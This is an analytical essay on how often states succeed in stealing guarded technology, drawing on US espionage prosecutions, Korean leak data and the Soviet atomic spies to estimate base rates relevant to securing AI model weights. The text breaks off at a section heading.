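# How often states steal guarded technology, and what that means for AI model weights

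## What counts as state theft of a guarded technology

A state steals technology when its government, or someone working for that government, takes technical knowledge that a company or agency in another country keeps secret. *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2025) traces the practice back to the monks who took the secret of silk making out of China in the sixth century, and notes that George Washington and Alexander Hamilton endorsed a programme to obtain the secrets of British textile makers. Espionage helped East Germany keep pace with West German industry during the Cold War. The main American law on the subject dates from 1996, when the chief worry was France. Since the 2000s attention has moved to China, and many of the best-documented modern cases come from American prosecutions with a Chinese connection.

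### Technology, state and outcome

A crown-jewel technology is one that its owner guards closely because the owner's commercial or military lead depends on keeping it secret. DuPont's chloride-route process for making titanium dioxide, a white pigment used in paint, plastics and paper, is a commercial example. According to the Justice Department's *Summary of Major U.S. Export Enforcement, Economic Espionage, Trade Secret and Embargo-Related* (2015), DuPont invented the process in the late 1940s, invested heavily in improving it, and held the largest share of a market worth roughly $12 billion a year.

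A determined state is a government that gives a target high priority and keeps trying after failures, using several routes. A ministry that only accepts an unsolicited file does not qualify.

The word "theft" also covers three separate events. An attempt is an effort to take the secret. Acquisition means that the state or firm behind the effort receives it, and use means that someone makes something work with it. In the DuPont case, the attempt began in the 1990s, when Walter Liew, who later ran a consulting company in California, met Chinese officials and learned that they had made the chloride process a priority. Liew assembled a team of former DuPont employees. Acquisition came when his company sold DuPont's secrets to the state-owned Pangang Group companies for more than $20 million. Use would require a working factory, and the buyers' plan for one in Chongqing with a capacity of 100,000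 tons doesn't show that it ever ran.

### Insiders, intrusion, and purchase or hiring

States get guarded technology through insiders, intrusion, and purchase or hiring. An insider is a person with legitimate access who takes the secret or passes it on. Intrusion is unauthorised entry into computer systems to copy information. Purchase or hiring means that a state, or a firm it backs, buys or enters a joint venture with a company that owns the technology, or recruits people who know how the technology works. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank ITIF, similarly divides Chinese practice into cyber intrusions, insider theft and "technology transfer disguised as collaboration", but says that the movement of talent is a legitimate and even beneficial part of innovation.

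Under American law, stealing a trade secret is a crime for insiders and intruders alike, and prosecutors can often charge intruders with computer fraud as well. Buying a company or hiring its engineers is not in itself a crime. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021) lists the improper ways of getting a secret: theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage, and breaking a duty of secrecy or inducing someone else to break it. Reverse engineering (taking a product apart to learn how it works) and independent derivation are lawful. A state-backed firm may therefore outbid an American employer for an engineer, but it may not pay the engineer to bring the employer's files. Under export law, sending military technical data abroad without a licence can also be a crime, even if nobody stole the data.

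Real cases often mix the channels. Pangang's suppliers in the DuPont case were contractors selling a service, but what they sold came from former insiders. China's Thousand Talents Program, a recruitment scheme launched in 2008, had drawn more than 7,000 participants by 2018. Kao and Tadepalli call most forms of research collaboration legitimate, yet several thefts in their data involved the programme. They exclude forced technology transfer, in which a government demands technology from a foreign company as a condition of doing business. That is defensible in a study of theft, but it means their count doesn't cover every way a state obtains technology.

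### The Economic Espionage Act

Until 1996 American companies dealt with stolen trade secrets mainly by suing. The Economic Espionage Act created two federal crimes. Section 1831, "economic espionage", covers theft for the benefit of a foreign government. Section 1832, "theft of trade secrets", covers theft for the benefit of anyone other than the owner. The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024) sets out how they differ:

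| | Section 1831 | Section 1832 |
|---|---|---|
| Intended beneficiary | A foreign government, or an entity or agent tied to one | Anyone other than the owner |
| Kind of benefit | Economic, reputational, strategic or tactical | Economic |
| Injury to the owner | No intent required | The thief must intend it or know it will follow |
| Link to commerce | None required | The secret must relate to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce |
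| Maximum prison term | 15 years | 10 years |
| Standard maximum fine for a person | $5 million | $250,000 |

Both sections protect trade secrets. A trade secret is information that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret, and that has economic value because others who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means. The definition covers financial, business, scientific and technical information, so it is much broader than "crown-jewel technology".

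The Act punishes an attempt as severely as a completed theft. Appeal courts have held that a person can be guilty of attempting to steal a trade secret even if the material on offer was not one, provided the person believed it was. Neither section requires the intended beneficiary to gain anything. A conviction can therefore establish an attempt without establishing that a foreign state received the secret or could use it. Anyone counting acquisitions has to look at the facts of each case rather than the verdict.

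### Linked to China, or directed by China

A case can involve a Chinese competitor, a Chinese citizen or a job in Shanghai without the Chinese state having asked for anything. To separate such cases from state theft, the Act uses the term "foreign instrumentality", which means an entity that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors, commands, manages or dominates. *18 U.S.C. § 1831 Element Four*, the Justice Department's guidance for prosecutors, cites the 1996 Senate debate to explain that majority state ownership is not enough by itself, and that a company with only a 10 percent state stake can still qualify. The test is whether the government directs the company's activities in practice. If a foreign company takes a secret and there is no evidence of government sponsorship or coordinated intelligence activity, only section 1832 applies.

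The DuPont case passed that test, and in 2014 it produced the first jury conviction under section 1831, almost eighteen years after the Act. Other cases with a Chinese connection look different. Klaus Pflugbeil, a Canadian and German national living in Ningbo, was, on the facts of his case, a businessman stealing for his own firm. He took battery-making secrets from a former employer and used them to build a China-based business that he co-owned. The Justice Department announced a sentence of 24 months.

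Hanjuan Jin's case is harder to classify. She had worked at Motorola as a software engineer for nine years and was carrying company documents when she tried to leave the United States. The Justice Department (2012) reported that a judge convicted her on three counts of trade-secret theft and acquitted her on three counts of economic espionage for China and its military. At sentencing, where a lower standard of proof applied, the judge found that she had been willing to betray her adopted country.

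Counting only section 1831 convictions would probably miss some state operations, just as counting every case with a link to China would include a good deal of private crime. Chenguang Gong, an engineer with American and Chinese citizenship, transferred more than 3,600 files from a research company in the Los Angeles area. The Justice Department said the stolen technology was designed to detect nuclear missile launches and track hypersonic missiles, which puts it among the most sensitive kinds of technology. Gong pleaded guilty to one count of trade-secret theft, but that plea doesn't establish whether a state was behind the theft.

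Published lists handle the problem differently. CSIS, another Washington think tank, lists 152 publicly reported cases in its *Survey of Chinese-linked Espionage in the United States Since 2000* (2022). Where CSIS could identify the actor and the intent, 45% of the actors were Chinese military or government employees and 30% were private Chinese citizens. CSIS's updated list has 224 cases, but it also covers covert influence operations, which are not technology theft, and it excludes more than 1,200 intellectual-property lawsuits by American companies against Chinese entities. Kao and Tadepalli attribute 129 of their 164 cases to China. In most of the 164 cases, they could not identify a company behind the theft, in part because many of the people involved meant to found their own start-up or supply a small firm.

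### Three tests of the definitions

David Yen Lee was a technical director at Valspar, an American paint company. Between November 2008 and March 2009 he downloaded about 160 secret paint formulas from the company's secure network, according to the Justice Department's *Former Paint Manufacturing Chemist Pleads Guilty to Stealing Trade Secrets* (2010). Meanwhile, he negotiated a job as a vice president at Nippon Paint in Shanghai. He resigned on 16 March, and federal authorities arrested him on the 26th, the day before he was booked to fly to Shanghai. The plea agreement valued the material at between $7 million and $20 million, and a judge later sentenced Lee to 15 months in prison.

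Lee's crime was legally complete. The indictment, *United States of America v. David Yen Lee*, charged him with possessing stolen trade secrets under section 1832, and he did possess them. Kao and Tadepalli nevertheless class the case as unsuccessful, because they count a theft as successful only when the information reaches a beneficiary. Their rule is more useful for judging how often outsiders obtain secrets, and it matches the distinction between attempt and acquisition. The formulas may well have been among a paint company's most valuable secrets, but the case is a failed attempt by an insider rather than state theft, because the indictment names no foreign government and does not accuse Nippon Paint of asking for the files.

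The Orbit Irrigation case is the opposite. Orbit, a sprinkler company in Utah, employed Janice Kuang Capener to run operations at its plant in Ningbo. A Chinese manufacturer, Zhejiang Hongchen, made some of Orbit's products under contract. The Justice Department's *Federal Charges Filed In Case Involving Alleged Theft Of Trade Secrets* (2012) alleged that Capener took customer, sales and pricing information from Orbit's databases, and that she and Hongchen used it to sell to Orbit's customers at lower prices. Capener pleaded guilty to trade-secret theft in 2014 and received 90 days in prison. Hongchen also pleaded guilty, and paid a $100,000 fine and $300,000 in restitution. Prosecutors dropped the charges against Hongchen's chief executive.

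Here the information reached a competitor, and prosecutors say the competitor used it. Kao and Tadepalli call the case emblematic, and it fits their definition of economic espionage, which includes pricing strategy. But the competitor already made some of Orbit's sprinklers, so it had little need to steal a sprinkler design. It lacked the price list. Although the theft succeeded, no guarded technology was at stake and there was no sign that a government was involved, so the case provides almost no evidence about whether states can get crown jewels.

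Suppose an engineer spends fifteen years improving a secret manufacturing process, then takes a better-paid job at a state-owned company abroad and brings no files. American prosecutors hold that memorising a trade secret and passing it on can be theft. They also accept that the Act does not cover people who use knowledge and skills they developed lawfully, and they prefer physical evidence of copying, because without it a defendant can claim to have had the same idea independently. *Circuit Court Opinion Confirms Broad Scope of Federal Criminal Trade Secrets Statute*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, recounts that the court in Jin's appeal read the law broadly. The court thought it enough that Jin meant to study the documents and so become a "walking repository of knowledge" about a Motorola system. Jin had documents, though, while the engineer has only tacit knowledge, which is skill that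 people gain through practice and that documents do not capture.

If the engineer only applies that skill, nobody has stolen anything, though the foreign company may still end up with a working process. This counts as acquisition by hiring. It will rarely appear in a list of prosecutions, but for some technologies it may matter more than the cases listed there.

### Base rates and reference classes

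A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in a defined class of past cases, called the reference class. It serves as a starting estimate for a new case. If governments tried to steal ten comparable secrets and succeeded with six, the base rate is 60%. Someone guarding a similar eleventh secret would start from 60% and adjust for whatever makes the new case unusual.

The success rate can depend on which cases are counted. In the DuPont, Valspar and Orbit cases, two of the three attempts to steal a company's confidential information succeeded. Excluding Orbit, which involved no technology, makes the rate one in two. Counting only attempts on behalf of a state leaves just DuPont, and the rate becomes 100%. Three cases are far too few to estimate a rate, but the choice of which cases to count also changes the figure in larger collections.

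The success rate also depends on whether one counts attempts or technologies. If a government fails four times to get a technology and succeeds on the fifth try, its success rate is 20% by attempt and 100% by technology. Either way, the count includes only cases that came to light. Kao and Tadepalli warn that the typical espionage case may still be undetected, and may look very different from those they could study.

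### Why people ask about model weights

A frontier model is an AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Its weights are the numbers learned in training, stored as files. Together with the model's architecture (its structure before training begins), they are enough to run it. RAND (2024), a study of how to secure weights, called them the "crown jewels" of an AI organisation because they hold the results of all the computing power, data and research that went into training. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, whereas processing a thousand tokens (about 750 words) with a finished model costs less than half a cent. A thief who copies the weights avoids the training cost. The architecture contains far less information, and RAND observed that an engineer could carry it out in their head.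 Algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that developers use to build and improve models, are spread across code, documents and people.

RAND pointed to one irreversible leak of a model that was then among the best available, and to a second leak that arguably qualifies. It cited press reports about models from Meta and Mistral.

The argument that states will try to steal model weights rests mostly on their record of spying in other fields. Jensen (2023), in testimony to the US Congress, cited a dataset that links China to 90 cyber-espionage campaigns since 2000, 30% more than Russia, and judged that China's pursuit of AI was "unlikely to be any different". This is hard to dispute as a forecast of attempts, but a count of campaigns cannot show how many of them obtained what they were after, which is what a company guarding weights would most want to know.

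## How often recorded attempts succeed

In December 2025 the economists Kao and Tadepalli published a dataset of 164 cases of attempted economic espionage against American companies. They say it is the most comprehensive they know of, and they attribute 129 of the cases (79%) to China. The thief delivered the information to a beneficiary in 126 cases (77%), and the other 38 attempts failed.

Kao and Tadepalli first searched CourtListener, a non-profit legal database, for cases under the Economic Espionage Act, and then went through about 3,000 Justice Department web pages that mentioned economic espionage. They added cases from lists compiled by think tanks, journalists, a legal scholar and a private campaigner. Because the government does not prosecute every incident, they also searched news articles, company statements, calls with investors and the websites of cybersecurity firms. They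 left out incidents in which intruders took only customer data, such as passwords.

They coded each case by hand as a success or a failure, and report that press releases and court documents usually make the outcome clear. They counted a theft as a success regardless of how much the thief delivered or to whom, so a few useful documents given to a start-up count as much as a complete manufacturing process given to a ministry. The coding still seems to reflect a real difference, since revenue later fell at the firms that lost information but not at those where the attempt failed.

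Semiconductor makers were the most frequent targets, with ten cases, followed by makers of plastics and synthetic resins with six, paints with five, and pharmaceuticals and navigation equipment with four each. Kao and Tadepalli found that 88% of the targeted industries make goods with both civilian and military uses, compared with 47% of industries in general. In more than half of the cases, the target was one of the three largest listed companies in its narrow line of business. This makes the dataset more relevant to the theft of companies' most valuable technology than a general list of trade-secret crimes would be, although it also includes less sensitive information, such as a price list for sprinklers.

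The 164 cases are not a random sample of all attempts. If they were, the true success rate would probably lie between 70% and 83%, but the error from non-random selection could be far larger than that range allows for.

### Counts that have no success rate

The CSIS survey, often cited alongside this dataset, cannot confirm the 77% because it does not tally how many of its 224 reported instances of Chinese espionage against the United States since 2000 achieved their aim. It excludes the company lawsuits mentioned earlier, spying on American firms inside China, spying on other countries, and the many attempts to smuggle controlled goods to China, but it includes political and military espionage. Among the cases where CSIS could identify the actor and the intent, 54% sought commercial technology, 29% sought military technology, and 17% sought information on civilian agencies or politicians.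 Chinese military or government employees took part directly in 49%, and 46% involved cyber espionage.

The two collections also overlap. Kao and Tadepalli used the CSIS survey as a source, and the DuPont, Valspar, Orbit and Motorola cases all appear in that survey, so agreement between the collections is weak evidence that either is complete.

The success rate calculated from the survey depends heavily on what one counts as a case. One entry from 2011 covers hackers who broke into at least 48 chemical and defence companies and stole trade secrets. It would become at least 48 successes if each victim were counted separately. Another entry, from 2014, covers repeated attempts by the Chinese company Huawei to steal robot designs from T-Mobile. Counting each attempt would turn that entry into several cases, some of them presumably failures.

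CSIS says its list is probably incomplete and "more anecdotal than we would like". About 69% of the incidents on it came to light after Xi Jinping took office, but CSIS notes that a rise in reported cases since 2009 may reflect more spying or more willingness in Washington to name China.

South Korea's National Intelligence Service detected 107 leaks of industrial technology to other countries between 2021 and 2025, according to The Korea Herald's *Nearly 4 in 10 S. Korean industrial technology leaks involve semiconductors* (2026). Semiconductors accounted for 40, displays for 21, and electrical and electronic technology for 10. Thirty-one leaks involved "national core technologies", which the government designates as critical to security and the economy. This category is the closest official equivalent to a crown jewel in any of these counts. In one of the best-known cases, a former Samsung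 manager allegedly passed the company's process for making 18-nanometre memory chips to ChangXin Memory Technologies, a Chinese competitor.

Heavier penalties have not visibly reduced the number of leaks. Seoul Shinmun's *“中으로” 5년간 반도체 기술 40건 해외로 샜다* (2026) reported a steady rate of around 20 a year, with about twice as many at small and medium-sized firms as at large ones. *Beyond North Korea, Seoul’s spy law targets tech theft* (Moon, 2026) reported that China is the largest destination for the leaks that South Korea detects. A Chinese destination does not mean that Beijing ordered the leak. Until September 2026, South Korea's espionage law covered only acts for an "enemy state", which in practice meant North Korea. The new provision still requires prosecutors to prove a link to a foreign country or an equivalent organisation, and it does not expressly mention private foreign companies.

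The Korean figures support the American finding that chip technology is a favourite target. They do not show how often attempts succeed, because the published totals combine completed leaks with attempts that investigators stopped.

### Correcting for cases nobody recorded

The 77% success rate covers only attempts that became public. It leaves out successful thefts that nobody discovered, which would raise the rate, and failed attempts that nobody reported, which would lower it. Whether the true rate is above or below 77% depends on which omission has the larger effect.

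The correction is short. Let S be the true number of successes and F the true number of failures. Suppose that a share *s* of the successes and a share *f* of the failures get into the dataset. The dataset will then show *s* × S successes and *f* × F failures. Setting these equal to 126 and 38 and dividing one by the other gives

S / F = (126 / 38) × (*f* / *s*)

The true odds of success equal the observed odds, about 3.3 to 1, multiplied by the share of failures that are recorded and divided by the share of successes that are recorded.

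Suppose that 40% of failures and 10% of successes become public, a ratio of 4. The 38 recorded failures then represent 95 actual failures, and the 126 recorded successes represent 1,260 actual successes. The true success rate is 1,260 out of 1,355, or 93%. If instead 10% of failures and 40% of successes become public, the ratio is 1/4, and the same records represent 380 failures and 315 successes. The true success rate is then 45%.

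| Failures' recording rate ÷ successes' recording rate | True odds of success | True success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33 to 1 | 97% |
| 4 | 13 to 1 | 93% |
| 1 | 3.3 to 1 | 77% |
| 1/4 | 0.83 to 1 | 45% |
| 1/10 | 0.33 to 1 | 25% |

The overall level of secrecy doesn't affect the estimate. If 99% of successes and 99% of failures stay hidden, the success rate is still 77%. Failures would outnumber successes only if a success were more than 3.3 times as likely as a failure to become public.

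Nobody has measured the ratio, but it probably differs between kinds of attempt. When an employee who has already copied the files fails, as David Yen Lee did at Valspar, it is often because someone caught him, and an arrest produces a court record. If he succeeds, his employer may never notice. For attempts that get this far, the ratio is probably above 1 and the true success rate above 77%. There are exceptions, such as a thief who copies the files but finds no buyer, whose failure would leave no more trace than an undetected success.

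Undetected intrusions also make the recorded success rate too low. Kao and Tadepalli quote a 2011 report by the security company McAfee, whose author believed that every sizeable company with valuable secrets had been breached or soon would be, and that most victims rarely found out. McAfee sold protection against such breaches, and Kao and Tadepalli call the claim "staggering". But even if only a much weaker version were true, many successes would be missing from the record.

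At earlier stages, the record misses more failures than successes. No one issues a press release when an engineer ignores a suspicious job offer or a mail filter stops a malicious message. If these count as attempts, almost no failures are on record and the true success rate could be very low. That would be little comfort to the owner of a secret, because attackers can send more messages at almost no cost. The 77% is more useful as a rough success rate for serious attempts, and for those it is more likely to be too low than too high.

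### People who may have stolen nothing

A dataset can also contain thefts that never happened. In May 2015 armed FBI agents arrested Xiaoxing Xi, the chairman of Temple University's physics department, for allegedly sending Chinese researchers the design of a secret device called a pocket heater. The blueprints showed a different device, whose design was patented and public. Prosecutors dropped all charges. A dataset that counted the indictment would have recorded a successful transfer of technology to China.

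Kao and Tadepalli checked each incident by hand, which should have kept out the most obvious mistakes. The effect of any that remain depends on whether they were coded as successes or failures. Suppose 16 of the 164 cases, about a tenth, were false. If all 16 are among the successes, removing them lowers the success rate from 77% to 74%. If all 16 are among the failures, removing them raises the rate to 85%. The second possibility deserves some attention because an innocent person's case will often look like a failed attempt, with an accusation but no sign that a secret was passed on.

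*Prosecuting Chinese "Spies"* (Kim 2018) estimates how often people charged under the Economic Espionage Act may be innocent, using a sample of 136 cases from 1997 to 2015 with 187 individual defendants. Kim searched the federal courts' electronic records by charge rather than relying on press releases, because prosecutors choose which cases to publicise. The records do not generally give a defendant's race, so he inferred it from names. He called defendants "possibly innocent" if a court acquitted them, if prosecutors dropped every charge, or if they pleaded guilty only to making false statements. By that measure, 21% of defendants with Chinese names were possibly innocent, as were 22% of all those with Asian names and 11% of those with Western names.

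The 21% are only "possibly" innocent because, as Kim acknowledges, prosecutors may drop charges in exchange for testimony or because a judge excludes key evidence. The group is just ten people, two of whom won acquittals, so a few different outcomes would have moved the figure by several points. Kim also treated four fugitives, all Chinese, as guilty, which could make the figure too low.

The gap persisted in a larger sample. *Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* (Kim 2021) covered 190 cases and 276 defendants up to 2020. It found that 25% of defendants of Chinese descent were possibly innocent, compared with 11% of those with Western names, the same figure as in the smaller sample. Among Asian defendants whom Kim took to be American citizens, about one in three were possibly innocent. Kim produced this update with the Committee of 100, a Chinese American organisation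 that campaigns against discrimination, but the counts come from public court files that others can check.

A 2016 opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, *Is racial bias to blame for the high number of Asian Americans*, had found a similar pattern when it sorted cases by country instead of name. Prosecutors won convictions in 66.7% of 39 cases involving China and in about 87% of cases involving other countries.

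Fang and Li (2021), in *Red Scare?*, tested whether prejudice explains the gap. They collected 253 cases with 419 defendants, 35 of them companies, and applied an outcome test. If prosecutors are prejudiced against Chinese suspects, they will charge them on weaker evidence, and more of those cases will end in dismissal or acquittal. Among defendants whose cases had closed, this happened to 30 of the 99 with Chinese names (30%) and 39 of the 215 others (18%).

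| | Kim, 2018 | Kim, 2021 | Fang and Li |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 136 | 190 | 253 |
| Defendants | 187 | 276 | 419 |
| Outcome measured | Acquitted, charges dropped, or guilty only of false statements | The same, plus similar minor offences | Dismissed or acquitted |
| Chinese-named defendants | 21% | 25% | 30.3% |
| Comparison group | 11% (Western-named) | 11% (Western-named) | 18.1% (all others) |

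The last column is not directly comparable with the other two, because its comparison group includes other Asian defendants and companies.

### Replies to Kim and to Fang and Li

In a chapter-length reply to Kim, *Economic Espionage and Trade Secret Theft Cases in the US*, James Mulvenon argues that Kim's study has methodological and empirical flaws, and that nationality, not ethnicity, is the key variable in technology theft for China. CSIS similarly considers Chinese nationals who come to study or work promising targets for recruitment, and Americans of Chinese descent very unlikely to be recruited.

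That view is compatible with Kim's numbers. If citizenship predicts spying and ancestry does not, then investigators who react to ancestry will accuse many innocent Chinese Americans, and Kim found the highest rates of possible innocence among Asian American citizens. But Fang and Li found no statistically significant difference in case outcomes between Chinese Americans and Chinese nationals, so the point is not settled.

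According to Kim, defenders of the Justice Department argue instead that more people of Chinese descent spy because Chinese agencies and companies approach them. Kim says he cannot rule this out. It could explain why the share of defendants with Chinese names rose from 17% before 2009 to 52% afterwards, but not why more of the cases against them fail. Those cases may fail more often because prosecutors file charges before the evidence is ready when they fear that a suspect will leave for a country without an extradition treaty. Fang and Li doubt this, since the gap also appears when they compare Chinese Americans, who have much less reason to flee, with other American citizens.

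Fang and Li raise the hardest problem for their own analysis, which is that an average conviction rate can mislead about the standard prosecutors apply. Suppose prosecutors charge anyone they have at least a 60% chance of convicting. In one group, every suspect has a 65% chance of conviction. In another, half have a 65% chance and half have a 95% chance. On average, 35% of cases will fail in the first group and 20% in the second, even though prosecutors applied the same standard to both.

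Fang and Li give two answers. First, they use a model in which would-be thieves weigh the chance of prosecution. In equilibrium, everyone charged within an ethnic group is equally likely to be guilty, so the average is a fair guide to the borderline case. That is a strong assumption about engineers who may copy files once in a career, and Fang and Li say their test is only as credible as the model. Second, they looked separately at cases they considered borderline, such as those in which one defendant was convicted and another was not, and a gap of about 12 percentage points remained. But they chose these cases by how they ended, which is an imperfect guide to how thin the evidence was at the start.

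Their result also varies over time. The difference in dismissal rates was not statistically significant before 2012. After 2012 it was about 16 percentage points, but this was significant only at the loosest conventional threshold. Kao and Tadepalli nevertheless accept that prosecutions under the Act are biased against ethnically Chinese defendants. There is fairly good evidence that the cases against these defendants are weaker, but the evidence that prejudice is the reason is not as good.

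### The China Initiative

In November 2018, between Kim's two studies, the Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a programme to investigate and prosecute technology theft that benefited China. By 2021, prosecutors had brought more than 70 cases under it, many of which did not allege theft. *'Overheated'*, an investigation by the legal news service Law360, found that prosecutors had indicted nearly two dozen academics, the overwhelming majority for errors on government paperwork or alleged false statements, and that more of the cases had ended in dismissals than in convictions.

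Universities were an unlikely place to find stolen trade secrets. Kim found that only 3% of cases under the Economic Espionage Act alleged theft from academic or government research institutions, which he attributed to academics publishing most of what they know. In January 2022 prosecutors dropped all charges against Gang Chen, a professor at MIT. A month later the Justice Department replaced the China Initiative with a broader strategy against threats from foreign states.

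A success rate should exclude cases in which a professor failed to declare a Chinese grant, because that is not an attempt to steal a secret. Totals of "China Initiative cases" include them, but Kao and Tadepalli's definition excludes them because it requires the theft of a company's proprietary information.

### Who steals, and for whom

The Justice Department said on its website that 80% of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, according to MIT Technology Review's coverage of Kim's update. That percentage covers few cases, because only section 1831 covers economic espionage in the legal sense, and Kim found that just 31 of 276 defendants were charged under it. Across all prosecutions under the Act, 46% of defendants had allegedly stolen for a person or entity in China, and 42% for an American one. Fang and Li, who counted cases instead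 of defendants and covered a slightly longer period, put the shares at 36% for China and 51% for the United States. Many prosecutions under the Act involve employees who left one American company for another.

Any list that relies on press releases will also contain too many Chinese cases relative to the rest, because the Justice Department issued press releases about 83% of defendants with Chinese names and 51% of those with Western names, according to Kim. Kao and Tadepalli's search of court records reduces this problem but probably does not remove it. Their 79% is best read as China's share of the foreign thefts that American authorities, companies and journalists chose to make public.

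Court files identify the person who took the information more reliably than the one who wanted it. In cases that allegedly benefited China, Fang and Li counted 137 defendants with Chinese names and 17 with Western ones, so a Chinese beneficiary does not imply a Chinese thief. It does not imply a government's involvement either, since 49 of their 419 defendants faced charges under Section 1831, which requires a link to a foreign government. The 77% success rate therefore covers ambitious employees, private competitors and some state operations, and the published figures don't give a separate rate for states.

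Courts also see few of the people who work from abroad. Of the 33 fugitives in Fang and Li's data, 24 had Chinese names, and Kim found 17 more defendants who were out of reach when prosecutors publicly charged them. Only two of Kim's 276 defendants had allegedly stolen for Russia, yet the dataset that Jensen cited to Congress attributes roughly 70 cyber-espionage campaigns since 2000 to Russia. Not all of those campaigns sought trade secrets, but the contrast suggests that a country can spy a great deal and rarely appear in prosecutions.

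## How often a persistent state gets one particular technology

Kao and Tadepalli's 77% is a success rate per attempt. Anyone guarding a single secret needs to know the chance that a determined state will eventually get it, which is higher. How much higher depends on whether a failed attempt makes the next one less likely to succeed.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds and n the number of attempts. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, so that the result of one does not change the odds of the others, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

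1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt independently has a 20% chance of succeeding, the chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.8^10, or about 11%. The state therefore has about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once.

| Chance per attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% |
| 20% | 67% | 89% | 99% |

A defence that stops 95% of attempts gives the owner a better than even chance over ten attempts and a poor one over twenty.

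Real attempts are rarely independent, because an owner who catches one thief usually looks for others. Suppose that after each failure there is a chance c that the owner notices and closes every remaining route. The state can try again only if it failed and nobody noticed, which has probability r = (1 − p)(1 − c). Its chance of success within n attempts becomes

p × (1 + r + r² + … + r^(n−1)) = p(1 − r^n) / (1 − r)

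With p at 20% and c at 25%, r is 0.6 and the chance of success within ten attempts falls from 89% to 50%. More attempts hardly help, since even an unlimited number would give only 50%.

An average success rate can mislead in the same way when some targets are much harder than others. Suppose each attempt has a 40% chance of success against half of all targets and no chance against the other half. The average is still 20% per attempt, but ten attempts on every target will succeed against only about half of them. A long run of failures against one target is then good evidence that it belongs to the second half, so 20% is too high an estimate for the next attempt.

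Attempts can also help one another, as when a spy recruits a relative. The Soviet effort to get the atomic bomb includes examples of attempts helping and damaging one another.

### Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project was the American wartime programme, later joined by British scientists, that built the first atomic bombs. The Soviet Union learned about the bomb through Britain. In 1941 a British committee reported that about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would be enough for a bomb. John Cairncross, who worked for the minister overseeing the research, passed the report to Soviet intelligence, and it reached Moscow that October.

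The Soviet Union made no use of the secret for almost a year after acquiring it. The historian David Holloway gives two reasons in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018): German troops were approaching Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the security police, suspected a trap. Stalin did not order a project until September 1942.

Moscow then gave its officers in New York a list of leading American scientists to cultivate. The officers failed with every one, according to another historian, John Earl Haynes, in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *John Earl Haynes's Interview* (2017). The service later called the KGB and its military rival, the GRU, were both trying to recruit scientists, and they told each other little. The KGB spent years courting Clarence Hiskey, a chemist on the project, without knowing that he already worked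 for the GRU. Both agencies approached Robert Oppenheimer, the scientific head of the Los Alamos laboratory, where the bombs were designed. He refused and reported one approach to the army.

Stalin's purges of the late 1930s removed most of the KGB's senior officers in the United States, and by early 1941 only one experienced officer was left. The Soviet attempts of those years therefore shared a cause of failure that had nothing to do with American security.

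The KGB's luck changed in 1944. The main sources known today are these:

| Spy | Position | What the position gave access to |
|---|---|---|
| John Cairncross | Secretary to a British minister | The 1941 report that a bomb was feasible |
| Clarence Hiskey | Chemist in New York and Chicago | Gaseous diffusion, a method of enriching uranium |
| Klaus Fuchs | Senior theoretical physicist | Gaseous diffusion, then the design of the plutonium bomb |
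| Theodore Hall | Junior physicist at Los Alamos | The plutonium bomb |
| David Greenglass | Army machinist at Los Alamos | Models of the explosive lenses that set off the plutonium bomb |
| Russell McNutt | Engineer at a contractor | The design of the enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee |
| George Koval | Army technician in Oak Ridge and Ohio | Radiation safety, and the device that starts the nuclear reaction |
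| Oscar Seborer | Army electrical technician at Los Alamos | The plutonium bomb's firing circuit |

Fuchs, a senior scientist, was the most important source. He told Moscow that plutonium fissions spontaneously, a problem Soviet scientists could not have measured because they had no plutonium, and he gave a detailed description of the bomb. Moscow could check his account against those of Hall, a junior scientist, and Greenglass, a machinist. Because all three described the same weapon, the KGB had much less reason to fear that one of them was exaggerating or feeding it false information.

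Haynes names ten people in or near the American project whom Soviet intelligence approached or who volunteered. Six became sources. The other four were Oppenheimer; Joseph Weinberg, whose offer the FBI overheard through a hidden microphone; Martin Kamen, whom the army dismissed after he had lunch with a KGB officer; and Boris Podolsky, who wanted a post in Russia and had no interest in joining the project. Six in ten overstates the success rate per person, because it leaves out most of the scientists on Moscow's list. But even if that rate was much lower, the Soviet Union still got the technology.

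### Why compartmentation failed

Compartmentation, which means giving people only the information their jobs require, limited what Seborer could learn. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The fourth atomic spy* (2021) describes him as a technician who knew the firing circuit well but probably had only a general idea of the rest of the project. Compartmentation could not keep the design from Fuchs, who had helped to develop the implosion bomb and knew as much about it as anyone, because some people have to know how the parts fit together. Los Alamos also relaxed the rule for its scientists, who could discuss one another's problems at a regular colloquium.

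The project's guards worried most about Germany, followed by Japan and Italy, and ranked the Soviet Union, an ally, fourth. The army did not at first tell the FBI that the project existed. When both later had Kamen under surveillance, they worked separately, and their teams met at the door of the restaurant where he was having lunch.

Chance helped too. The army drafted Greenglass and Koval and assigned them to the project because it needed technicians, which Haynes considers sheer luck. Fuchs came with the British delegation. All three were communists, though even a very careful American recruiter would not have chosen them for their politics.

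Discovery eventually closed several routes at once. In 1945 the KGB had sent the same courier, Harry Gold, to collect information from both Fuchs and Greenglass. American codebreakers later identified Fuchs from old Soviet cables. Fuchs described Gold, Gold led the FBI to Greenglass, and Greenglass named his brother-in-law Julius Rosenberg, who had run a large network. But this happened in 1950, after the Soviet Union had tested its bomb. In the formula above, c reduces the state's chances only if the owner notices in time.

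### How many years the spies saved

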